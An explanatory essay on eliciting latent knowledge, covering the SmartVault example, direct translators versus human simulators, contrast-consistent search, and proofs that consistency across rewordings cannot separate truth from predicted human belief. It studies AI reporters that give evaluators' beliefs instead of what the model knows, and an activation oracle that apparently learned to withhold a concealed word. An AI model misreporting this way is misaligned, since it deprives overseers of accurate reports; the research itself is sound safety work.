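# Why agreement across rewordings cannot tell truth from predicted human belief

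## Two reporters that give the same answers wherever people can check

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI model to report what it knows, including facts that its overseers cannot check. Nobody can write an answer key for such facts, so some researchers instead search a model's internal state for a signal that stays the same when someone rewords a statement and flips when someone negates it. Truth behaves this way, but so does human belief. A person who thinks the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon will accept the claim in other words and reject its negation. If a model contains a good prediction of what people would believe, that prediction passes the same tests as the truth, so agreement across rewordings cannot show which of the two a method has found.

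### The vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu introduced the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond from thieves. The vault's owner does not know how to operate its many sensors and actuators, so an AI system does. The core of that system is a predictor, a trained model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. A search procedure runs through many action sequences, people score the predicted footage, and the vault carries out a sequence whose predicted footage looks good.

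Footage can look good even when the diamond is gone. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an account for general readers, describes a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens, so people see a diamond and approve. A search for plans that produce approved footage doesn't rule out plans that end with a photograph on the lens, and it may well find such plans without any thief. Extra cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on them because the owner would have to keep adding sensors to stay ahead of a system that keeps finding ways around them.

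They are hopeful because the missing fact should already be somewhere inside the predictor. Suppose the photograph peels off an hour later and the camera shows an empty pedestal. A predictor that forecasts this correctly must have represented the theft in some form, even during the hour when the footage looked normal. The owner would like to ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there.

The owner trains a reporter, a function that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions about the world in ordinary language. In Christiano and colleagues' statement of the problem, a solution is a training method that produces a model meeting three conditions. The model must take about as much compute to run as the original predictor, predict about as well, and never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than some other answer. They don't define "knows" formally,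 but they offer informal signs of it, such as a feature of the predictor's computation that tracks the fact in question and improves the forecasts because it does so. They also limit the problem to questions with clear answers. They leave open whether an object that a machine assembled from scratch counts as a strawberry, but if someone has swapped a chair for a replica, "it looks the same because nothing happened to it" is plainly the wrong answer.

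### Two ways to answer

The obvious way to train a reporter is to label cases that people fully understand, train it on those, and hope that it also answers correctly in harder cases. To see how this could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The two networks need not be similar. The human's might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "inside a robber's pack", while the predictor's might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there.

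One possible reporter, the direct translator, answers with what the predictor represents as true. It searches the points in space, finds the diamond, and translates its coordinates into the human's vocabulary. The other, the human simulator, takes only the footage and the action sequence from the predictor and answers with what a person would believe after seeing them.

| What happens in the vault | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
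|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off in full view | No | No |
| A thief tapes up a photograph and the footage gives the trick away | No | No |
| A thief takes it and the tampering leaves no sign that a person would notice | No | **Yes** |

Trustworthy labels exist only for the first three rows. The two reporters give the same answers on those rows, so they get the same loss (the error score that training reduces), and the training data don't favour either. If some of the labels are wrong, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces the mistakes. Christiano and colleagues claimed that nobody could say which reporter training would produce, and they wanted a method that works in the worst case. The Alignment Research Center, whose approach their 2021 report sets out, offered prizes for such methods in early 2022. It received 197 proposals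 and paid out $274,000, for ideas worth pursuing rather than for a solution.

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a forum post on the problem, argues that the "human simulator" is a reporter that reasons for itself, much as a person would, and never learns to consult the predictor. On this account, it gets hard questions wrong because it lacks the ability to get them right, so changing its motives would not help. The post rejects the reading that the name suggests, in which the reporter wants to tell people what they would like to hear.

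That seems correct for the vault, where the predictor works with footage and need not contain any model of its owner. But the same post briefly mentions that the predictor may itself encode what humans think, and that this information may be easier to read off than the state of the world. This looks like the more serious worry for language models, because they learn by predicting text that people wrote, and a representation of what people would say directly helps with that prediction. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies the distinction to language models in roughly this way, describing a model whose internal features track the truth while its outputs fit whatever an evaluator can observe.

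### The simulated human can be very well informed

Much of the 2021 report is about why designing a test to expose the human simulator is harder than it looks.

Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people who watch the footage, and then writes the labels. Say the camera software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. A viewer might consider numbers 12, 17 and 90, find nothing wrong, and conclude that the diamond is safe. Training penalises a reporter that simulates this viewer, because it gives the wrong answer. But a reporter that simulates a more careful viewer, one who checks all hundred flaws, gives the right answer, so training removes the naive human simulator and leaves a better one in place.

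The next step is to give the people AI assistants, which help them learn new science and recognise tricks that no unaided person could. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that the assistants are honest and work well. The matching bad reporter now makes the best inferences it can within the best human-understandable picture of the world that people and assistants could build with the available computing power. It fails only when tampering depends on something outside that picture. Their example is an attack that uses an unfamiliar physical effect in transistors to corrupt the camera's memory, under conditions that look harmless to everyone.

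"What a person would believe" could mean the beliefs of anyone from a distracted viewer to a well-equipped research team. A test that catches a reporter simulating the distracted viewer may not catch one simulating the research team. The strong version depends on the assumption that training a predictor can pick up useful knowledge more easily than assisted humans can come to understand it. Christiano and colleagues call this plausible but don't try to prove it. If it were false, the strong simulator would miss little of what the predictor had learned, and the choice between the two reporters would matter much less.

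### Truth, the model's belief and a person's belief

The table above assumes that the predictor is right, but it might be wrong. If an insider swapped the diamond for glass before the first frame, and nothing in the footage or the actions hints at it, then the diamond is gone but the predictor and the human both treat it as safe. A direct translator should still say "yes" here, because its job is to report what the predictor represents.

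*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines these cases exactly. An answer is truthful if it matches the state of the world. It is honest if it names the value most probable in the agent's own model of the world, given what the agent observes. An agent that gives the evaluator's best guess is an evaluation simulator, a more general term than "human simulator" because the evaluator need not be a person. The goal of ELK is honesty, because truthfulness would be too much to demand of any system with limited information.

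These answers can differ even if the model's sensors are no better than the person's. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its camera and laser-scanner data to a human operator. The operator gets the same data as the drone's system but sees the laser scans as an unreadable cloud of points, so the system may have a far more accurate picture of what is in front of the drone.

Experimenters mostly measure truthfulness, because they can compare answers with known facts but cannot look up a model's beliefs. Friedl and colleagues partly justify this by proving that, in suitable environments, an agent's honest answers are exactly the true ones once its capability passes some threshold, provided it is in a position to work out the answer. A weaker model's honest answers can be false, so a low score may mean only that the model did not know. Their framework also assumes that the agent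 and its developers describe the world with the same variables. It therefore sets aside the problem of translating one description into another, such as points in space into "inside the vault", which takes up much of the original report.

### Reporters that exist

The reporter was a thought experiment in 2021, but researchers have since built several. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, which they call oracles, to answer free-form questions about another model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. The training set had about a million examples, including yes-or-no questions such as whether a statement is true. One test used models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier technique that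 reads a model's internals.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained one module to turn activations into text and a second to rebuild the activations from that text (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). They used the modules in auditing the model Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Demand for such tools is growing because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the outputs may catch less (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026).

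These tools make the old question practical, because a trained reporter can pick up habits of its own. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on the activations of models that each concealed one word. In the clearest case, the oracle named the concealed word 35% of the time, compared with 94% for an oracle trained on the unmodified model. The word was still detectable inside the failing oracle, which had apparently learned to leave it out. This fault differs from simulating a human, and it arose in a deliberately narrow setting, but it shows that a reporter can have the right information and still not report it.

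### Doing without labels

A reporter trained on human labels inherits the limits of the people who wrote them. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) point out that both of the usual ways of training language models have this problem. A model that imitates human text can pick up common misconceptions, and a model that people reward for good answers can learn to produce errors that its raters miss. They instead ignored labels and looked for a structure that truth has and most other properties lack.

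A view is a transformed version of an input. Views of "The diamond is on the pedestal" include a paraphrase ("the pedestal still holds the diamond"), a French translation and a negation. An agreement objective is a training loss that rewards giving matching answers to different views of the same input, where matching means the same answer for a paraphrase or translation and the opposite answer for a negation. Applying this objective doesn't require knowing where the diamond is. Many irrelevant properties fail this test. For example, a sentence's length changes in translation, and its topic stays the same under negation when it should flip.

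Burns and colleagues used the simplest pair of views. They took a question, completed it once with "yes" and once with "no", and trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, to give each version a probability of being true. Write p for the probability of the "yes" version and q for that of the "no" version. The loss for one question is

(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could minimise this term alone by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises the probe unless one of the two probabilities is close to zero. The total loss is 0.01 for answers of 0.9 and 0.1, 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5, and 1.13 for 0.9 and 0.8, where the probe rates both versions as likely.

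Across five language models and ten sets of questions, the resulting probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one option. This was surprising for a method that never sees a correct answer. But the questions came from standard datasets on topics such as sentiment and everyday reasoning, where a competent person can usually tell the answer. They belong to the first three rows of the vault table, so a probe that tracked "what a person would say" could have scored just as well.

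Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, took the approach much further. Their method has a model label a whole dataset by itself. The method searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others and no two labels contradict each other. They used it to train a version of the assistant Claude 4 Sonnet that did about as well, on average, as one trained on production-quality human labels. They also tried a task that people do poorly, which is to identify the man's post in a pair of blog posts by a man and a woman. Their method reached 80% accuracy, the same as training on correct labels, while five human annotators reached 60%, so the method was not just copying human judgment on this task. The annotators' labels also passed the logical check that the method imposes on its own labels, even though 40% of them were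 wrong.

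## Why agreement scores both reporters equally

The blog-post annotators could be consistent and often wrong because a consistency check only compares answers with each other. It doesn't require knowing who wrote the posts, so wrong answers can pass as easily as right ones. A few lines of algebra show that any method that rewards only agreement between rewordings has the same weakness.

### The derivation

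Suppose every statement x in a collection is plainly true or plainly false. Its truth value, v(x), is 1 if x is true and 0 if it is false. Human belief, h(x), is 1 if a person who saw the same observations as the predictor would believe x is true, and 0 if they would believe it is false. A transformation t turns x into another statement, t(x). Its sign, s(t), is 0 if t keeps the meaning of x, as a paraphrase or translation does, and 1 if t negates x.

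Truth then obeys the rule

v(t(x)) = v(x) XOR s(t)

where XOR ("exclusive or") gives 0 if its two inputs match and 1 if they differ. Combining a value with 0 leaves it alone, and combining it with 1 flips it. Suppose a thief has taken the diamond without leaving any sign that a person would notice, and let x be "The diamond is on the pedestal". Then v(x) = 0. A paraphrase is also false (0 XOR 0 = 0), and the negation is true (0 XOR 1 = 1).

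The vault's owner believes x, so h(x) = 1. An owner who understands the sentences will also accept the paraphrase (1 XOR 0 = 1) and reject the negation (1 XOR 1 = 0). Human belief therefore obeys the same rule:

h(t(x)) = h(x) XOR s(t)

An agreement objective measures how far a reporter f departs from this rule. In its simplest form it adds up the squared differences over all the statements and transformations:

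L(f) = Σ [f(t(x)) − (f(x) XOR s(t))]²

Every term is zero whether f is v or h. A sum of squares cannot be negative, so both reporters reach the lowest possible loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove a related result in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* for the loss that Burns and colleagues used in their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS).

Designers often add a term that forbids constant answers, because a method that uses only paraphrases can reach zero loss by calling everything true. Wen and colleagues use their logical check for this purpose, since giving every example the same label would otherwise raise their main score. Such terms do not separate truth from belief, because people accept some statements and reject others, so h is not constant either. If a collection contains each statement and its negation, v and h both call exactly half of the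 sentences true, so a term that rewards an even split scores them the same.

The derivation needs five premises:

- Each statement is definitely true or false, and whoever runs the method knows which transformations keep the meaning and which negate it.
- A person's belief survives rewording and flips under negation.
- The person is wrong about some of the statements, and nobody has reliable labels for those.
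- The reporter can work out both v and h from the predictor's internal state.
- The objective depends only on the answers. It ignores how the reporter reaches them and how easily training finds that reporter.

The second premise describes an idealised person, since real people sometimes change their answers when the wording changes. The fourth premise seems fairly safe for capable language models. Farquhar and colleagues expect such models to represent what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe. They add that these representations will naturally have the consistency people expect of knowledge.

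v stands for the direct translator's answers only if the predictor is right. Where the predictor is wrong, its belief b(x) replaces v(x). If b obeys the rule, the algebra stays the same, and agreement cannot be used to distinguish the truth, the model's belief and the person's belief from one another.

### Errors come in whole groups

More rewordings might seem likely to expose the person's mistakes eventually. To see why they don't, let d(x) = v(x) XOR h(x), which is 1 for the statements that the person gets wrong. For any transformation,

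d(t(x)) = [v(x) XOR s(t)] XOR [h(x) XOR s(t)] = v(x) XOR h(x) = d(x)

The two copies of s(t) cancel, so rewording or negating a statement never changes whether the person is right about it. The statements that can be reached from x by rewording and negation form a group, and the person is either right about all of them or wrong about all of them. Repeated measurement usually exposes errors because they differ between readings, but the person's errors don't vary within a group. If someone asks the fooled owner in English, French and Japanese whether the diamond is there, and then asks whether it has gone, all four answers will be wrong and consistent with each other.

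A small example shows what agreement can and cannot establish. Suppose a person is right about two of four logically unrelated statements.

| Statement | Truth | The person's belief |
|---|---|---|
| A. Paris is the capital of France | 1 | 1 |
| B. Penguins can fly | 0 | 0 |
| C. The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon | 0 | 1 |
| D. In botany, a banana is a berry | 1 | 0 |

Four statements, each with three views (the original, a paraphrase and a negation), make 12 sentences, which can be labelled true or false in 2¹² = 4,096 ways. Under perfect agreement, the label of each original determines the labels of its paraphrase and negation, so only 2⁴ = 16 labellings have zero loss.

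Agreement has rejected 4,080 labellings, and this kind of filtering catches real failures. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes probes that other researchers had trained on labelled statements without negations. The probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the tests included negated sentences, even though the probes had also been trained on some other negated sentences.

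But agreement gives no reason to prefer any of the 16 labellings that remain. Now add correct labels for A and B, the two statements on which the person is right. Four labellings survive:

| A | B | C | D | Whose answers are these? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Someone who is wrong only about the banana |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **The truth** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **The person's belief** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Someone who is wrong only about the Great Wall |

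Seven more paraphrases of each statement would bring the total to 40 sentences and about 1.1 trillion possible labellings. Requiring paraphrases of the same statement to agree would still leave 16 labellings, and the two labels would still reduce those to four.

In general, n unrelated statements with k labels leave 2^(n−k) labellings. Each label halves the number, but a person can't reliably label the statements they are wrong about. If they are wrong about m statements, reliable labels can cover at most n − m, so at least 2^m labellings remain. For example, if a person is wrong about ten of 1,000 statements and the other 990 are labelled correctly, 1,024 labellings remain. If the person is wrong about only one statement and the rest are labelled correctly, two remain, the truth and the person's belief. A correct label for statement C would eliminate the person's belief, but it would have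 to come from somebody who knows better than the person does.

One objection is that many of these labellings are too arbitrary for any trained reporter to produce. Christiano and colleagues set aside such cases, including a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it says "banana". They expect ordinary regularisation (pressure during training towards simpler functions) to eliminate this reporter.

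Suppose the reporter is as simple as possible, reading two values, v(x) and h(x), and applying one fixed rule to them. There are 16 yes-or-no functions of two yes-or-no inputs. When someone negates the statement, both inputs flip, so the output must flip too. Only four functions do this: v, h and their opposites. One label for statement A removes the two opposites, leaving the direct translator and the human simulator. Assuming a simple reporter therefore rules out the arbitrary labellings but doesn't separate these two. If the reporter could also read a third party's beliefs, 16 functions would meet the negation requirement, including a majority vote among the three.

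### A believer who is coherent and wrong

Paraphrase and negation are the simplest consistency tests. Herrmann and Levinstein require more coherence than this before they count something inside a model as resembling a belief. Their requirement includes logical consistency, consistency with the laws of probability, and the same answer to sentences that describe the same situation, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". The belief measure should also work for combinations of sentences, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".

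A misinformed person can pass all these tests. Suppose the thief has taken the diamond and replaced the camera feed with fake footage. The owner considers four possibilities and gives each a probability. The predictor, which has far more information about the theft, does the same.

| Possibility | Owner | Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond there, footage genuine | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| Diamond there, footage fake | 0.02 | 0.01 |
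| Diamond gone, footage genuine | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Diamond gone, footage fake (what happened) | 0.04 | 0.97 |

The owner gives the diamond a 0.95 chance of being there and a 0.05 chance of being gone, which add up to one. The owner also gives the footage a 0.94 chance of being genuine. The chance that the diamond is there and the footage is genuine is 0.93, which is no higher than either chance alone, as the laws of probability require. The chance that at least one is true is 0.95 + 0.94 − 0.93 = 0.96, which matches the sum of the first three rows. If the owner learned that the footage was fake, they would sensibly lower the probability that the diamond was there to 0.02 / 0.06, or one third.

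The predictor passes the same tests with different numbers. It gives a 0.02 chance that the diamond is there and a 0.98 chance that it is gone. It gives a 0.02 chance that the footage is genuine and a 0.01 chance that the diamond is there and the footage is genuine, so the chance that at least one is true is 0.02 + 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.03.

A cleverer test of the same kind would not catch the owner either. Any four non-negative numbers that add up to one satisfy every law of probability, because the probability of any combined statement is the sum of the probabilities of the rows where it is true. Those laws don't determine which row describes what happened. Logic is the special case in which one row has a probability of 1 and the others have 0. A set of beliefs is logically consistent if they are all true in some possible world, which need not be the actual one.

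The derivation used yes-or-no answers, and probabilities can break its exact tie. On the question of whether the diamond is there, the CCS loss is 0.05² = 0.0025 for the owner and 0.02² = 0.0004 for the predictor. The predictor's loss is lower because it is more certain. An owner who was 99% sure that the diamond was there would have a loss of 0.0001, which is lower still. Someone who has watched flawless footage could easily be that sure, so a term that rewards confidence may favour either reporter.

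The blog-post annotators made coherent errors, though only in a modest sense. On the 48 pairs that Wen and colleagues used as examples for the model, the annotators' labels were perfectly consistent but only 53.8% accurate, barely better than chance. The consistency check was easy to pass, because it required only that an annotator who picked the first post over the second did not also pick the second over the first. We can infer little from it about how people would do against the full laws of probability.

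Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, had already argued that CCS and a related method that uses labels were unlikely to work for conceptual reasons, even if language models have beliefs. In their later paper, they require both coherence and accuracy on questions that the model should be able to answer. The accuracy requirement brings back the difficulty with labels A and B, because a usable test question needs a settled answer, and on settled questions the truth coincides with properties such as "true and believed by most Westerners".

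### What a further constraint has to do

Suppose a designer adds a requirement that a reporter can pass or fail. If v and h both pass, they remain tied. If both fail, the requirement rules out the truthful reporter along with the human simulator. If h passes and v fails, the requirement selects the human simulator. **A requirement therefore favours v over h only if v passes and h fails.** If the designer uses a penalty instead of a pass-or-fail test, h must receive a larger penalty than v.

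A strict constraint can still be useless by this standard. If the designer learns that exactly two of the four statements are true, that eliminates the first of the four surviving labellings, which marks one statement true, and the last, which marks three. The truth and the person's belief both remain, because the person believes one false statement and disbelieves one true one. If the person had been wrong only about the Great Wall, the same constraint would have separated the two. Whether it separates the reporters depends on which mistakes the person makes, and the designer usually doesn't know that.

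The designer also needs a reason to think that the truth satisfies the constraint in cases that nobody can check. Logical consistency is attractive because the truth is guaranteed to be consistent. But false beliefs can be consistent too, so a coherent believer can easily satisfy the constraint even when wrong.

Christiano and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that some set of false answers will pass any consistency checks people can apply, since otherwise the checks would be enough to determine the truth. They think people choose between consistent stories largely through inductive biases, such as expecting simple models that worked in the past to keep working.

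If the training objective scores both reporters equally, something else must determine which one training produces. Wen and colleagues tested this with pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the word "sun". They defined the sun poem as the correct answer but told the model only to judge which poem was better. Labels that always prefer the sun poem are perfectly consistent, but the method did no better than random guessing. The method also favours labels that the model can predict from one another, and a preference for the word "sun" is unrelated to what the model has learned about good poetry. The model's existing concepts therefore determined which answers the method found.

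This favors truth if truth is the most prominent concept that fits the data, but not if human belief is more prominent. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) lists human beliefs among the features that may be more prominent than truth.

Training with labels produces a similar tie between the two reporters, as in the vault example, and Friedl and colleagues prove that the problem is general. In one of their examples, a model trained to judge code from an engineer's correct labels may learn to predict the engineer's verdicts, which are wrong when the code has faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

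Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. A training method that does not distinguish between agents that perform optimally in training may then produce an evaluation simulator, which gives the evaluator's best guess. The theorem shows only that this can happen, not how likely it is. If the evaluator does make mistakes during training, and the agent can learn the pattern behind them, then every agent that is capable across all situations is an evaluation simulator.

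The tie that Friedl and colleagues describe lasts only while the training data leave out the cases that the evaluator gets wrong, and correct labels for those cases would break it. Agreement scores v and h equally on every statement, including the ones that people get wrong, so adding harder cases without labels changes nothing. But learnable errors in labels push training towards the simulator, and agreement avoids this because it uses no labels. A developer whose labels are bad would therefore gain something by switching to agreement, even though it would still score both reporters equally.

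### The same ambiguity in learning from pictures

The derivation concerns reporters that give one answer per statement, but research on images suggests that richer representations have the same problem. A common way to train an image network without labels is to make two versions of a picture, for example by cropping it and distorting its colours, and reward the network for representing both similarly. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, worked out what such training can recover.

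In their model, a fixed function generates each picture from a list of hidden quantities. The ones that stay the same in both versions make up the content, c, and the ones that may change make up the style. If x and x̃ are the two versions and g is the part of the network's output meant to capture content, the alignment loss is the average of

‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖²

which is the squared distance between the two representations. A network could make this zero by giving every picture the same representation. von Kügelgen and colleagues prevent this in one of two ways. They either require the whole network to be invertible, so that it loses no information, or reward the representations for spreading out, which they measure by entropy.

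They prove that, under their assumptions, a network that minimises the objective recovers m(c), where m is some unknown invertible function. Because m is invertible, someone who knew it could work back from m(c) to c. The representation therefore contains all the information about the content and nothing else. They call this block-identifiability. Training recovers the content as a block but does not separate the individual quantities inside it, which they did not set out to do.

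Paraphrasing a statement changes neither its truth nor what humans believe about it, so both belong to the content. Suppose for simplicity that the content c consists only of truth v and human belief h, so c = (v, h). An invertible network could return (v, h), (h, v) or (v + h, v − h), all with zero alignment loss. In the third case the truth is half the sum of the two outputs, but the objective doesn't identify that combination as the truth. A reporter with only one output has the same ambiguity, because any function of the content alone, including v and h, stays the same across versions.

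The theorem does not apply directly to true-or-false statements. It assumes that the hidden quantities are continuous, that a smooth, invertible function turns them into pictures, and that the researcher knows how many content quantities there are. Negation also fits awkwardly, since it flips the truth instead of preserving it. Von Kügelgen and colleagues believe that their results hold more broadly, but for yes-or-no answers the counting argument already proves the point. The theorem also shows that even a representation with many outputs and unlimited data can leave the individual coordinates unidentified.

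Their experiments also show that the choice of alterations decides whether a property counts as content. They trained networks on computer-generated images of objects whose colours and positions they knew, then tried to predict those properties from the learned representation. They could predict the background colour perfectly (a score of 1.00) when large crops were the only alteration, but hardly at all (0.01) when colour distortion was the only one. The distortion had turned background colour from content into style, so training discarded it.

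To discard human belief in the same way, a designer would need a transformation that changes h and leaves v alone. This is the separating criterion applied to the choice of views, and paraphrase, translation and negation do not meet it. Views that do may be hard to find, since von Kügelgen and colleagues report that even for images it can be difficult to design an alteration that leaves a specific property unchanged. Even then, some trace of human belief would probably survive, because people are right about most things and so their beliefs correlate with the truth. In one simulation where style depended on content, the researchers could still predict the style from the learned representation with a score of 0.80.

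## What label-free probes found when a character's opinion competed with the truth

An agreement objective gives truth and human belief the same score, so only an experiment can show which one a given method finds. In 2023, Google researchers tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), then a leading label-free method. They added a fictional character's opinion to each text, so a probe could track either the opinion or the correct answer. When the character stated the opinion outright, the probes usually tracked it. This effect was weaker when the character only implied the opinion, and it is still unclear whether any probe had found a belief.

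### How CCS works

Burns and colleagues used two versions of each question, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and called them a contrast pair. For film reviews, the endings were "positive" and "negative". They fed both versions to a language model and recorded its activations at the end of each, which gave them two long lists of numbers per question.

The two lists differ partly because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and partly because one is true and the other false. Only the difference in truth is useful, so Burns and colleagues tried to remove the effect of the wording, a step called normalisation. They subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, then did the same for the "No" texts.

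Suppose one activation goes up by 10 for "Yes" and down by 10 for "No", and goes up by 1 for a true text and down by 1 for a false one. The "Yes" texts then have values of 11 if true and 9 if false, and the "No" texts have values of −9 if true and −11 if false. If half of the correct answers are "Yes", the two groups' averages are 10 and −10. Subtracting each group's average from its values leaves 1 for every true text and −1 for every false one.

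The probe multiplies each normalised activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights and the constant, but not the language model, to minimise the sum of the consistency loss, (p − (1 − q))², and the confidence loss, min(p, q)², where p and q are the probabilities for the "Yes" and "No" versions. Burns and colleagues trained each probe from ten random starting points and kept the run with the lowest total loss.

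To answer a new question, the probe averages p and 1 − q and checks whether the result is above 0.5. This sorts the questions into two groups but doesn't show which group has the answer "yes". Swapping p and q leaves the loss unchanged, so a probe that gives high probabilities to all the false texts does as well as one that gives them to all the true texts. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and reported the higher accuracy. This uses correct labels, though only to choose which group counts as "yes", and it means no probe can score below 50%.

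They also described a way to tell which group is true without labels. If statements A and B are in different groups, one of them is true, so "A or B" must be true, and the group that contains it is the true one. But a coherent person's beliefs follow the same rule, so if the probe had found human belief, this step would only identify the statements that people accept.

### The hope that few features behave like truth

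Nothing in the loss refers to truth, so Burns and colleagues relied on the expectation that few other features in a language model would be consistent in the way that truth is. Their results gave this some support. Probes trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets, slightly better than probes trained and tested on the same dataset, so whatever the Amazon probes had found was not specific to product reviews.

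In another test, each prompt started with absurd answers meant to mislead the models, such as the claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS probes on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the probes were not just reproducing the model's output. But the absurd answers had little effect on the other five models, and starting the prompts with correct answers instead gave similar results, so the extra text may simply have confused UnifiedQA.

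Burns, the first author, accepted in December 2022 that a future model would probably represent both what is true and what people would say, and that CCS might find the wrong one. Current models might represent only what people would say. Burns hoped that even a future model would consistently represent only a few such features. A model benefits from tracking whether a claim is true and whether people believe it, but rarely from tracking one celebrity's opinion of every claim. A researcher could therefore collect the candidates one by one, finding a consistent feature and then searching for another uncorrelated with it. Burns guessed that identifying the model's own belief among them would then take one to three bits of information, enough to distinguish two to eight candidates. Even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, seemed manageable.

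Burns suggested choosing between the candidates with questions that are too hard for people. The feature for human belief should give a probability near 50% on these, because people don't know the answer, while the feature for the model's own belief should give a confident answer. This could work for questions that people recognise as hard, but not in the vault, where the owner has seen convincing footage and is sure the diamond is there. Both features would give confident answers, so the check would not show which was the model's own.

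Farquhar and colleagues also doubted that the list of candidates would be short, since the beliefs of many groups are useful for predicting internet text. An early reply to Burns gave a toy example of how long the list could be. Suppose a model stores each of d unrelated facts in its own activation, with +1 for the fact and −1 for its negation. A probe can give each activation a positive or negative weight, and every combination of signs gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation. There are 2^d combinations, or more than a million for 20 facts. The person who proposed the example thought real models were unlikely to store facts this way, but expected them to store groups of facts, such as those that one party's supporters accept, which a probe could also combine in many ways.

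### Two theorems about the loss

Farquhar and colleagues proved in December 2023 that the CCS loss favours truth over no other yes-or-no property of a question. Take any property that divides the questions into two groups, and let h be 1 for one group and 0 for the other. The property could be the correct answer, or it could be whether the question contains the letter z. Now consider a probe that gives the "Yes" version the probability p = h and the "No" version the probability q = 1 − h. Its consistency loss is

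(h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0

The probe's confidence loss, min(h, 1 − h)², is also zero because either h or 1 − h is zero. The total loss is therefore as low as possible, and the probe's final answer, the average of p and 1 − q, is h.

This failure is broader than the tie between truth and human belief, because human belief at least resembles knowledge and the presence of the letter z does not. Both satisfy CCS because it only compares the two versions of each question, and any property of the question itself is the same in both versions. The probe only has to combine that property with the "Yes" or "No" at the end.

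Their other theorem applies to imperfect probes. Start with any probe and choose any set of answers to the questions. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the chosen one, replace p with 1 − p and q with 1 − q. The altered probe now gives all the chosen answers, and its consistency loss has not changed:

((1 − p) − (1 − (1 − q)))² = (1 − p − q)² = (p − (1 − q))²

The confidence loss needs a small correction first, because the original version favours low probabilities. For example, the total loss is 0.05 when p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, but 0.02 when p = 0.1 and q = 0.8. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason for this bias and used min(p, q, 1 − p, 1 − q)² instead. With this change, the total is 0.02 in both cases, and in general the altered probe has the same loss as the original probe.

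These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. A CCS probe only takes a weighted sum of activations, so it may be unable to compute some properties. The probe that training produces also depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expected CCS to find the most salient feature, the one that stands out most in the activations, whether or not it represented knowledge.

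### Random words and stated opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on three language models that were already dated by the end of 2023: Chinchilla-70B (70 billion parameters), T5-11B (11 billion) and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B with extra training in following instructions. They took texts from IMDb (film reviews), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and DBpedia (short texts to sort by topic). They ran each method with 50 random seeds, which for CCS meant 50 different starting points.

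The experiments compared CCS with two standard methods that ignore consistency. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most, and k-means sorts the data into two clusters. Both methods used the difference between the activations for the two halves of each contrast pair.

In one experiment, each text ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random but the same for both halves of a pair. On film reviews with Chinchilla, the label-free methods had been good at telling positive from negative, but the added words reduced their accuracy to 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means separated the "Banana" reviews from the "Shed" reviews instead. The CCS results were split, with a substantial number of the 50 probes identifying the random word with 100% accuracy.

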